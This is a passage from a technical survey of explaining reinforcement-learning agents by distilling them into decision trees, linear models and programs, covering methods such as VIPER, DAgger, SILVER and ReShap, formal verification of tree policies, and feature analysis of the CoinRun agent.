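An L1 penalty simplifies the tests for first-layer neurons, because each test uses only that neuron's own weights and the penalty sets most of them to zero. Deeper tests combine the weights of all the active neurons below. In the example, the coefficient of x₂ in the last test is −3, the sum of −1 from h₁ and −2 from h₂, and no weight in the network has that value. An input drops out of such a test only if every active neuron has zero weight on it or the contributions cancel exactly. If each first-layer neuron uses a random 10 percent of the inputs and ten neurons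 are active, a second-layer test still involves about 65 percent of the inputs. For this reason, Orfanos and Lelis recommend the penalty mainly for networks with a single hidden layer.

Their most readable policy has one hidden neuron and drives a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. After they dropped the small terms by hand, the tree became "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right", and the return fell only from 92.8 to 92.2. They acknowledge that they assumed the larger trees were interpretable and did not evaluate whether they were.

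### Learning a tree from examples

Most researchers instead fit a tree to examples, usually with the CART algorithm. At each node, CART picks the one feature and threshold that best separate the actions, then repeats this on both branches. Single-feature tests are easy to read, but they handle diagonal boundaries poorly. One oblique test, x₁ > x₂, captures the boundary x₁ = x₂ exactly, while a tree of single-feature tests that cuts the unit square into 25 columns, with one x₂ threshold in each, needs 50 leaves to be right in 99 percent of the square.

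The simplest way to collect examples is to record the network, now called the teacher, while it plays. This is known as behaviour cloning, and it leaves the tree without training in states that only its own mistakes lead to. An algorithm called DAgger fills this gap:

1. Let the teacher act, record the states with its actions, and fit a tree.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches.
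3. Label those states with the action the teacher would have chosen there.
4. Add them to the earlier examples, fit a new tree, and go back to step 2.

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also takes into account how much a mistake costs. If the tree takes action a in state s and the teacher takes over afterwards, the loss is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V and Q are the teacher's value functions. Added up along the tree's own path, the expected losses equal the difference in return exactly:

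return of teacher − return of tree = E[ Σ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

CART cannot minimise this sum directly, so VIPER draws training examples in proportion to the largest possible loss in each state:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

Suppose an agent walks along a cliff. In 90 of 100 states the path is wide, and the worst action lowers the return by 1. In the other ten, a wrong step ends the episode and lowers the return by 10. If each state is weighted by the loss from its worst action, a tree that is wrong only in the ten dangerous states has 90 percent fidelity but is right on only 90 of the 190 units of weight, or 47 percent. This weighting is crude because it depends only on the worst action. If three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10, although confusing the two best actions would lower the return by only 0.1.

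On Atari Pong, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. VIPER needed 769 nodes to win all 21 points, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459, so raising the score from 20 to 21 made VIPER's tree about six times as large. Smaller trees may exist, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not reach the best available trade-off between size and performance.

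### Copying the return or the choices

A method that weights mistakes by how much reward they lose can produce a good controller that describes the teacher poorly. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. An exit near the left end gives a reward of T, and the right end gives slightly less. The teacher walks left and steps into the exit. The rule "always left" disagrees with the teacher at only one step, but it misses the exit and receives no reward. "Always right" receives nearly the full return, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. VIPER's loss therefore favours "always right", but someone who used that rule to predict the teacher's moves would get the direction wrong.

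Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, try to copy both the return and the choices. They fit a linear policy using a bound of the form

return of surrogate − return of teacher ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³),

where A is the average advantage Q(s, a) − V(s) of the surrogate's actions in the teacher's states, and D measures the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Training raises A and lowers a stand-in for D. The bound itself is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, yet D = 0.02 already allows a loss of 198. A practical advantage is that the method works from a fixed set of records, whereas DAgger and VIPER need a teacher that can label new states.

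The Pong tree also differs from its teacher in its inputs. The teacher, a DQN agent, received images, but the tree received only a few numbers describing the ball and the agent's own paddle, not the opponent's. In other experiments, Atari Pong agents lost their skill when researchers hid the opponent's paddle. If this teacher had the same weakness, the tree could not have copied it, so reading the tree would not reveal it.

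### Measuring readability without readers

A tree's node count, a common measure of its readability, can't be used to compare it with a linear rule or a small network. Studies with human subjects could make that comparison, but they are expensive. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, instead use two proxies that a computer can measure. They use the time a policy takes to choose one action as a proxy for the work of following a single decision by hand, and the size of its program in bytes for the work of reading the whole policy.

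Tracing one decision through a tree can take much less work than reading the whole policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests but uses only ten of them per decision. In a small neural network, every decision uses nearly all the weights, so tracing one decision takes about as long as reading the whole network.

Before measuring each policy, Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" it into plain Python, writing out every multiplication and comparison. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements regardless of how many parameters they had. They trained about 40,000 students by imitation on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games with object coordinates as inputs. The students were linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and networks with up to two layers of 16 neurons.

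Trees were more readable than networks when measured by decision time, which agrees with earlier studies of human users, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean, so a test on the ball's height takes the same time and nearly the same number of bytes as a test on an unexplained activation. Kohler and colleagues did not test people themselves, so their results support claims about the length of a policy more than claims about how well anyone understands it.

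### Whether a readable policy must earn less

The usual argument for a trade-off is that short programs can represent fewer policies than a large network, so restricting the search to them can exclude good policies but cannot add any. The counterargument is that a good policy may be simple even if training needs a large network to find it. Bastani and colleagues take this view of networks in general, saying they do better because they are easier to train.

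Kohler and colleagues found that the trade-off between readability and reward depends on the task. In LunarLander, students could become more readable up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise. In Pong, only students above a minimum level of readability solved the game, and a tree was best. In Seaquest, where a state has 180 numbers, no student solved the game. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be.

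The Pong result suggests that a simpler policy can generalise better, the explanation Kohler and colleagues favour. But the less readable students may instead have been badly fitted, since the networks among them were trained with a software library's default settings. Pong also counted as "solved" at a score of 14 out of 21.

Results also depend on the task in other experiments. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes, to ready-made agents. The table lists some of their results alongside VIPER's.

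| Task | Tree | Network's return | Tree's return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 | Bastani and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker2d | up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 | Ringer and Tokic |
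| LunarLander | up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 | Ringer and Tokic |

On HalfCheetah, the VIPER tree kept 96 percent of its teacher's return and the other tree kept only 56 percent, but the other tree's teacher was about twice as good. The share of return that a tree keeps therefore depends partly on how much its teacher had learned. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also warns that a tree policy will perform poorly if no tree approximates the teacher well.

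The return also depends on the type of tree. On Walker2d, Orfanos and Lelis measured an average return of 771 for VIPER trees with a fixed action in each leaf and 4,600 for those with a linear formula in each leaf. Their own oblique trees of the same depth earned 4,797. Replacing constants with formulas recovered most of the lost return but gave the reader much more arithmetic to follow.

### Cutting a tree back while watching the return

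Ringer and Tokic start from a large tree and shrink it step by step. One of their methods counts how often the agent passes through each node, removes a batch of the least used, and runs the smaller tree in the environment. If the return falls too far below the previous step's, or below a fixed minimum, the method rejects the cut and tries each half of the batch separately. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which never changes the tree's behaviour. Danesh and colleagues used the same kind of check on return when they deleted branches from state machines.

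Measuring the return at each pruning step protects nodes that are rarely used but important. In Cart-Pole, the method reduced the tree to six leaves while maintaining performance. In the LunarLander version with continuous actions, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Ringer and Tokic think pruning may remove overfitted branches. Some of this variation may also be chance, since the standard deviation between episodes was 164 with 116 leaves and 91 with 32. A procedure that keeps whichever cuts score well will also tend to overestimate the final tree's return unless the tree is retested on new episodes.

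Whether a cut is accepted depends only on the return. A cut that changes many of the tree's choices is still accepted if it doesn't harm the return, so the shorter tree can perform as well as the full tree while matching the network's choices less closely.

### A power-grid tree that outlasts its teacher

In one power-grid study, a tree worked well despite departing far from its teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a PPO agent in a simulator to prevent overloads on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The agent chooses among 219 switching actions that change how lines, generators and loads connect to busbars. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained the tree only on states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit, and drew three actions from the agent's probabilities in each state.

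The resulting tree has 100 leaves and a depth of 18. It agreed with the network's most probable action in 78.3 percent of test states, and its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9 percent. Two actions dominated the network's choices, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. In the drawing of the tree's top levels, one group contains 89.6 percent of the samples and has a single dominant action. If the full tree never splits that group and the test states have the same distribution, always choosing that action would match the network's most probable action in at least 67.9 percent of states.

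The tree controlled the grid better than the network. It survived the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network, and earned an average reward of 5,584 instead of 4,530. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action by chance, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. They did not report results for the network always taking its most probable action, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from removing this randomness. A random forest of 100 trees also survived 59 episodes and earned almost the same reward. It matched the network's first choice in only 63.3 percent of states, so the success of the tree and the forest evidently did not come from matching the network.

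The tree and the network also relied on different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled one input at a time and measured the effect. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree on which busbar each element was connected to. One possible reason is that the connections reflect the agent's earlier switching, which may help to predict its next action. Shuffling is unreliable when inputs are correlated, as these probably are, but the tree's first tests are about busbar connections, which confirms the result for the tree. An operator who took these tests as the network's reasons would probably be wrong.

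The tree performed well on average, but it could still create dangerous conditions. In one episode that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not verify the tree formally, and they recommend separate safety checks before anyone uses it.

### Proofs about trees and claims about networks

Bastani and colleagues built VIPER mainly for verification, which means proving that a controller has some property in every state of a given range. They verified a controller for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A 31-node tree earned the maximum score in 50 test games. A solver then searched all allowed starting positions and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, so the flaw was specific to the tree. They fixed it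 by adding a test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

This suggests that a tree can misrepresent the network without undermining verification, because only the deployed controller needs to be verified. The network is used to train the tree, and once the tree is in control, its tests are the reasons for its actions. The flaw in the tree does not show that the network is safer, since Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether the network fails from other positions. Networks are also much slower to verify. Checking how far an input could change before the action changed took under three seconds per state for the Atari Pong tree. For a network, the same kind of check took from 12 to 649 seconds in four states and was unfinished after an hour in a fifth state. Kohler and colleagues object to using such times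 to compare readability, since different programs do the checking, but the tree is still faster to verify in practice.

The reply is sound for people who deploy the tree, but it doesn't help those who keep the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with simulated drones trained to find targets on a grid while exchanging messages. It fits a tree to each drone's policy. (*MAVIPER* (2022) had earlier extended VIPER to several agents.) The trees' fidelity was 78.2 percent with the original observations as inputs and 97.9 percent with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

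| Maximum depth | Internal nodes per tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not reported | 91.2% |
| 12 | not reported | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the tree's size but raised fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal intend the full trees for automated verification and suggest that people read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

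A program that computes probabilities in such models put the risk of a collision at 0.3 percent, below the limit of 1 percent. This is a result about a model built from the trees, in which the other drones follow statistics from simulations. To extend it to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derive the bound

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε,

where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of states in which tree and network disagree. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the second term is 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a risk below 1 percent, the fidelity would have to be above 99.9965 percent.

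They therefore simulated the networks directly for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2 percent. That is reassuring, but this evidence comes from the simulation and does not depend on the tree.

Two of the three NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of the VIPER paper pointed out that proving a deployed tree correct requires a model of the environment, which is often unavailable. The safety proof for Cart-Pole covered only ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. The Atari Pong tree also needs another program to turn the screen into positions and speeds, and a proof about the tree does not cover that program's mistakes.

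## Trees and linear models fitted to hidden-layer features

Decision trees work poorly when they test single pixels, so the Atari Pong tree received positions and speeds from a separate program. But the network's early layers already turn the screen into features, and its later layers use them to choose the action. A surrogate can take these features as inputs and replace only the later layers.

### Where to cut the network

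As before, F is the layers up to the cut and g is the layers after it. The researcher runs the agent, records the activations z = F(x) and the network's action, and fits a readable model T so that T(z) matches g(z).

The choice of layer determines how much of the policy's computation T has to reproduce. The earlier policy with two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), goes right if h₁ − 2h₂ > 0. An exact tree on the inputs needs three tests, while a tree on h₁ and h₂ needs only one oblique test, h₁ > 2h₂. The policy is no simpler in the second case, because the tree leaves out how h₁ and h₂ are computed from the inputs.

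The Atari agents discussed below use a standard image encoder from the software library Stable-Baselines3. With 16 features, nine actions and the library's default output layer, the possible cuts compare as follows:

| Cut | Inputs to the surrogate | Parameters it replaces | Parameters left in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the screen | 28,224 | 128,329 | 0 |
| after the convolutional layers | 3,136 | 50,345 | 77,984 |
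| after the 16-feature layer | 16 | 153 | 128,176 |

A late cut gives the surrogate few inputs, and training has already shaped them so that a simple rule can separate the actions. In this network, g is then a single linear layer, which a linear model can copy exactly, but 99.9 percent of the parameters remain unexplained. With an early cut, the surrogate covers more of the computation. Its inputs also still correspond to positions on the screen, so a researcher can check what each one responds to. But there are many more inputs, and the action depends on them in a more complicated way, so the tree has to grow or lose fidelity.

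### Sparse oblique trees and the editing test

Hada and colleagues developed this construction for the image classifiers LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, and VGG16, a larger one for photographs. Their results concern classes of images and may not carry over to an agent, whose mistakes change its later inputs.

They used oblique trees because trees with one feature per test cope badly with many correlated features, which is what a hidden layer usually provides. Their training algorithm, called Tree Alternating Optimization, minimises

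classification loss + λ · Σ ‖wᵢ‖₁,

where wᵢ holds the weights of the test at node i. CART builds a tree from the top down and never returns to an earlier test. This algorithm starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights, and improves it in repeated passes from the leaves upwards:

1. At each leaf, it sets the label to the most common class among the examples that arrive there.
2. At each decision node, it checks for every arriving example which of the two branches would currently give the lower loss.
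3. It refits the weights of that node by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, so that the test sends examples to their better branch.

Nodes at the same depth receive different examples, so the program can refit them in parallel. If the penalty drives all of a node's weights to zero, every example goes the same way and the program removes the node. Raising λ therefore gives a smaller tree with fewer features per test, with some loss of accuracy.

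The finished tree makes predictions that go beyond the examples. Suppose the only path to the class "left" requires 0.8z₁ − 0.5z₃ > 0.2. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so if z₁ is held at zero, this expression cannot exceed zero and the test fails. The tree then predicts that the network will never output "left".

Hada and colleagues made edits of this kind in the network itself, using a mask that blocks chosen neurons and leaves g in place. They report that such masks can make a network assign every image to one chosen class, never predict a chosen class, or confuse a chosen pair of classes. With a matched random control, such a result shows that the named neurons matter to g, but not what they represent.

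One could easily run the same test on an agent by blocking the features that the tree uses for "left" and checking whether the agent stops going left but otherwise plays normally. The agent studies below did not run this test.

### Shapley values over 16 features

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogates to the hidden features of agents that play MsPacman, which has nine actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. They trained the agents with DQN, PPO and A2C, an actor-critic algorithm related to PPO. Their encoder reduces four frames of the game to 16 features instead of the library's default of 512, so the agents were built for the analysis. Comparing a surrogate with such an agent doesn't show how the narrow layer affected the agent's own performance.

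To measure how much each feature contributes to a decision, they used Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players. Let v(C) be the average output of the policy when only the features in the set C are known and the rest vary as they do in visited states. With n features in the full set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

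φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. It is the average change in v when feature i becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. With 16 features there are 32,768 such sets for each feature, and in practice programs approximate the sum.

This definition can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Return to the corridors with a lamp at every bend, and suppose the network looks only at the wall. Count "turn" as 1 and "go on" as 0. Bends make up 20 percent of the visited states, so with nothing known the average output is 0.2. At a bend, knowing about either the wall or the lamp raises it to 1, and knowing about the other as well adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets

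½(1 − 0.2) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

The lamp scores as high as the wall because it predicts the action equally well. Another weakness, for a policy that always picks one action per state, is that the formula averages the numbers assigned to the actions. Averaging makes sense for two actions coded as −1 and 1, but not for nine directions.

### From 36 states to every visited state

SILVER, the method that Qian and Zhao extended, handled tasks with two actions. Their version works like this:

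1. Let the agent play 1,000 episodes, and compute the 16 Shapley values for each sampled state.
2. Sort these vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the recorded state whose vector is most nearly equidistant from the two centres.
4. Ask the agent which action it takes in that state.
5. Fit a decision tree, a linear model and a logistic model to these states and actions.

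Step 4 is the "RL-guided labelling" in the title. The original SILVER inferred the action from the clusters, a method that fails when a state lies near several of them.

The MsPacman surrogates were trained on 36 states, one for each pair of the nine clusters. The logistic model for the PPO agent also has 36 parameters, including the intercepts, and can choose only four of the nine actions. It is also doubtful that these states lie on the agent's decision boundaries, because the clustering ignores the actions, and a state can be equally far from two cluster centres without being near a point where the agent's action changes.

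Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the clusters and fitted the same three kinds of model to all the states the agent visited in 1,000 episodes, which came to 173,506 states for one MsPacman agent. They still computed Shapley values, but only to comment on the result, not to choose the states the surrogate learns from. Their method is therefore behaviour cloning on hidden features, and its training data cover ordinary play far better than 36 states could.

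The table shows how much of the agent's return each surrogate kept.

| Task | Agent | Tree | Logistic model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
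| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out the A2C agents in the two Atari games because each took the same action in every state, so any surrogate could match them. The LunarLander surrogates received the task's eight physical inputs, such as height and speed, and therefore replaced the whole network. Percentages are hard to interpret in LunarLander because returns can be negative, and when the teacher's return is near zero, even a small difference becomes a large percentage.

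The linear model failed because it predicts the number of the action and rounds the result. In the standard numbering for MsPacman, 6 is up-left, 7 is down-right and 8 is down-left, so a prediction halfway between up-left and down-left becomes down-right. Qian and Zhao rounded down, while ReShap rounds to the nearest number, so an output of 6.76 would mean up-left under the first rule and down-right under the second. Qian and colleagues themselves call this use of regression ill-posed.

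The logistic results are more puzzling. If the agents kept the library's default, the 16 features feed directly into one linear layer, and the most probable action is the one with the highest score. A logistic model can represent this rule exactly, so its loss of a quarter of the return in MsPacman would then come from the fitting. A reader who wanted a linear rule could read the layer's own 153 weights and biases instead.

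### Why fidelity and return come apart

Qian and Zhao report two cases in which fidelity predicted return poorly. In MsPacman, the logistic model for the PPO agent matched the agent's action in 82.9 percent of states but played poorly. In RoadRunner, the tree for the DQN agent matched the agent's action in only 54.7 percent of states but scored slightly higher than the agent.

They conclude that fidelity measures agreement and not success at the task, but they don't explain how the two cases came about. The identity behind VIPER may explain them. In it, the surrogate's shortfall in return equals the sum of what its actions lose compared with the teacher's. Fidelity weights every disagreement equally, whereas a disagreement adds nothing to this sum if the two actions are equally good, a large amount if the surrogate's action is fatal, and a negative amount if the teacher was wrong.

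Here are two invented surrogates, each of which makes 100 decisions:

| Fidelity | Harmless disagreements | Harmful disagreements | Helpful disagreements | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 14 | 3, costing 20 each | 0 | −60 |
| 55% | 40 | 3, costing 5 each | 2, gaining 20 each | +25 |

Both games allow such patterns. In MsPacman, many directions in a maze corridor point into a wall and have no effect, so most decisions matter little, while a few near the ghosts matter a great deal. A surrogate that matches its teacher in the corridors but not near the ghosts has high fidelity but dies early. Its mistakes can also lead it to positions that its teacher never reached, for which it has no training data. RoadRunner has 18 actions, some of which differ only in whether the player also presses the fire button. Where the button does nothing, confusing two such actions lowers fidelity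 without changing the return.

Harmless disagreements can explain why a tree matches its teacher's return, but not why it exceeds it. Either the tree avoided some of the teacher's mistakes, or it scored higher by chance in the test episodes. The margin was small, so chance is a real possibility. In ReShap, with new agents and far more training states, the tree for the DQN agent earned 98.9 percent of its teacher's return. Deciding between the explanations for either game would require listing the disagreements and estimating how much each one changed the return.

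ReShap adds a cleaner comparison because both surrogates imitated the same agent. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0 percent of states and the logistic model in 73.0 percent. However, the tree achieved only 45.6 percent of the agent's return, while the logistic model achieved 198.4 percent. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a controller, but fidelity should come first when explaining the agent, because the logistic model disagrees with the agent in more than a quarter of states despite its higher return.

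### A threshold on feature 12

Qian and Zhao's tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173. In one of their examples, feature 12 meets this condition, feature 4 is then below 2,305 and feature 2 is below 6,695, so the tree chooses action 7.

A reader can follow these steps without learning anything about the game. Feature 12 is a weighted sum of thousands of convolutional activations, with negative results set to zero. It might rise when a ghost approaches, when few pellets remain, or for several unrelated reasons. The last is likely, because the layer has only 16 features, while the positions of Ms. Pac-Man and the four ghosts alone take ten numbers and the pellets add many more. A researcher can collect the frames on each side of the threshold and look for what each group has in common, but the tree does not supply that interpretation.

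The number 12 is also arbitrary, because if two features trade places and their weights move with them, the network computes exactly the same actions. Qian and Zhao remark that features numbered above 10 contributed most in MsPacman, while lower-numbered ones also mattered in RoadRunner. That difference reflects only the order in which the program stored the features.

ReShap uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn a path through the tree into a reason that fits the game. In the printed example, the explanation is that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs, which was all the information the model had. In the ReShap tree for LunarLander, one path fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and its rotation is below a threshold. The two trees have the same form, and the LunarLander tree is readable only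 because of its inputs. Qian and Zhao, like the ReShap paper, list the Atari features' lack of meaning as a limitation.

Qian and colleagues print each ReShap tree cut down to a depth of three for legibility, but they measured the fidelity and return in the table on the full tree. The printed tree may play much worse than the full one, which may be too long to read.

### What the human study measured

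Qian and colleagues tested readability on 50 people. Each participant saw four MsPacman states with the decision tree and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts, but don't state an average accuracy or rating in the text, and conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

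Such a result could establish little because of what the questions ask. The second question gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. All three values fall below their thresholds in Qian and Zhao's tree, so the answer is action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can get this right, even without having seen the game. The task also asks for the tree's action rather than the network's, so even a perfect score would not show whether the tree helps people predict the agent.

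The questions put to participants may also refer to the wrong tree. The paper says they refer to its own tree for the PPO agent, whose printed example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. But the questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's paper. If participants saw that older tree, their answers and ratings concern a surrogate fitted to 36 states, not the one ReShap proposes.

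In a more demanding study, researchers would show people a new situation, such as a ghost blocking the usual route, and ask them to predict what the agent will do. They would then compare people who had the tree with people who had only watched the agent play, to see whether the tree improved their predictions.

### Starting from named concepts

Another approach is to choose concepts that people can name, such as "ghost nearby", and have the surrogate base its decisions on them, as Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) do in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*. Readers can understand a test on such a concept directly, unlike a test on feature 12, but the network itself may not use the concept at all.

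Whether a surrogate's concepts come from the designer or the network depends on how the method obtains them. If a designer lists the concepts and a program computes their values from the game state, they are the designer's, and the surrogate never uses the network's hidden layers. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees used hand-designed features of this kind. The features raised fidelity, which shows that they help predict the drones' actions, but the networks may compute something else.

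In the corridors, "lamp" and "wall" agree in every visited state, so the tree may pick either concept even if the list includes both.

A researcher can tie the concepts more closely to the network by reading them from its activations with linear probes and fitting the surrogate to the probes' outputs. This rules out concepts that the layer doesn't contain in readable form, though not the lamp, which a probe can read from the wall signal. (Sparse dictionaries reverse the order: they learn directions from the activations first, and people try to name them afterwards.)

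Comparing two surrogates can show that a list of named concepts is incomplete. Suppose a tree fitted to the named concepts reaches 85 percent fidelity, and a tree of similar size fitted to the hidden features reaches 98 percent. The layer then probably contains something that affects the action but is not on the list. If the two trees had equal fidelity, that would not prove the list correct.

To show that the network itself uses a concept, the researcher can apply the editing test of Hada and colleagues to the direction named after that concept. If "ghost nearby" makes the agent turn back, removing its direction from the activations should make the agent keep walking towards the ghost. Until some edit changes the agent's behaviour as predicted, the concept is only the designer's description of what the agent does.

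## The CoinRun agent: factoring one convolutional layer

Researchers can also take directions from the activations and name them afterwards, instead of starting from a list of concepts. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this for an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. They reduced one convolutional layer to a few directions, named most of them after objects in the game, and edited the network's weights to test two of the names. In 2021, other researchers moved the coin the agent was supposed to collect, and the agent ran past it.

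### The game and the layer

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the right end. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. OpenAI reports in *The generalization challenge* that agents trained on an earlier set of Sonic levels played those levels very well but new ones poorly.

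The network receives a single 64-by-64-pixel image and has no memory. Two small squares painted in the corner show how fast the agent is moving. The network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and it outputs nine action scores and a value estimate. Because the coin gives a fixed bonus and the discount factor is 0.999, the value estimate is close to the probability that the agent will finish the level. After about 2 billion steps of training with PPO, the agent failed fewer than one level in 100.

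Hilton and colleagues simplified a standard network to make it easier to analyse, and later researchers reused the design for an agent that plays another game, Heist. Cutting the convolutional layers from 12 to five helped most. It concentrated the features that detect objects in the third layer, which has 32 channels, instead of leaving them spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features. Hilton's group analysed only this layer because they found it much harder to name anything in the others, so their results describe only the most readable layer of a network designed to be readable.

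### Non-negative matrix factorisation

At each position in the image, the layer outputs 32 numbers, one per channel. Collect these numbers from a few thousand observations in a matrix A, with one row for every position in every observation and one column for every channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H.

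Each row of H is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of W gives the strength of every direction at one position. The researcher chooses the number of directions.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and NMF with two directions finds (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3):

| Position | Channel activations | Strength of (2, 1, 0) | Strength of (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
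| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm receives only the channel activations. A person then looks at the images, sees a coin wherever the first direction is strong and an enemy wherever the second is, and names the directions "coin" and "enemy". The second channel responds to both objects, but the directions separate coins from enemies. Because no entry can be negative, one direction can't cancel out part of another.

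NMF and a sparse autoencoder both express activations as sums of learned directions, but NMF uses fewer directions than there are channels, while a sparse autoencoder usually uses more. A weakness of both is that they can merge things that always appear together, like the wall and the lamp in the corridors, into one direction.

Hilton and colleagues named the real directions by looking at the patches of game images where each was strongest. With 16 directions, their labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", "left end of platform" and "long left-facing wall". Some labels were only partly right. When they searched each part of the screen separately, they found that the coin direction also responded to a speed square in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. Most directions consisted almost entirely of a single channel, so in this network NMF mainly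 selected channels rather than unmixing them.

### From named features to the value estimate

To find out how a feature affects an output, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, the method that Danesh and colleagues applied to branches in their state machines. Here the path starts at zero activations in the hidden layer and ends at the actual activations z. If v(z) is the value estimate that the later layers compute from z, activation zᵢ receives the contribution

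zᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂v/∂zᵢ(αz) dα,

which is zᵢ times the average slope of v along the path. The contributions add up to v(z) − v(0).

The average matters because the slope can change as the activation rises. Suppose the value estimate rises by 0.1 per unit of a coin activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. At an activation of 4 the slope is zero, so multiplying the activation by that slope would give the coin no credit. The average slope from 0 to 4 is 0.05, which gives the correct contribution of 0.2.

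Hilton and colleagues found that NMF worked better on these contributions than on the activations. They put positive and negative contributions in separate rows, because NMF can't handle negative numbers. The resulting directions matter to the value estimate, whereas a factorisation of activations may include directions for variation that doesn't affect the later layers. They then coloured each image to show which features raised or lowered the estimate and where.

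Hilton and colleagues used this display to explain failed episodes. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent drifted too far right and hit it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. They also looked for errors in the value estimate, which once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. These explanations are plausible, but they chose the episodes by hand. Rerunning the first episode with the buzzsaw visible in front of the enemy would have tested its explanation.

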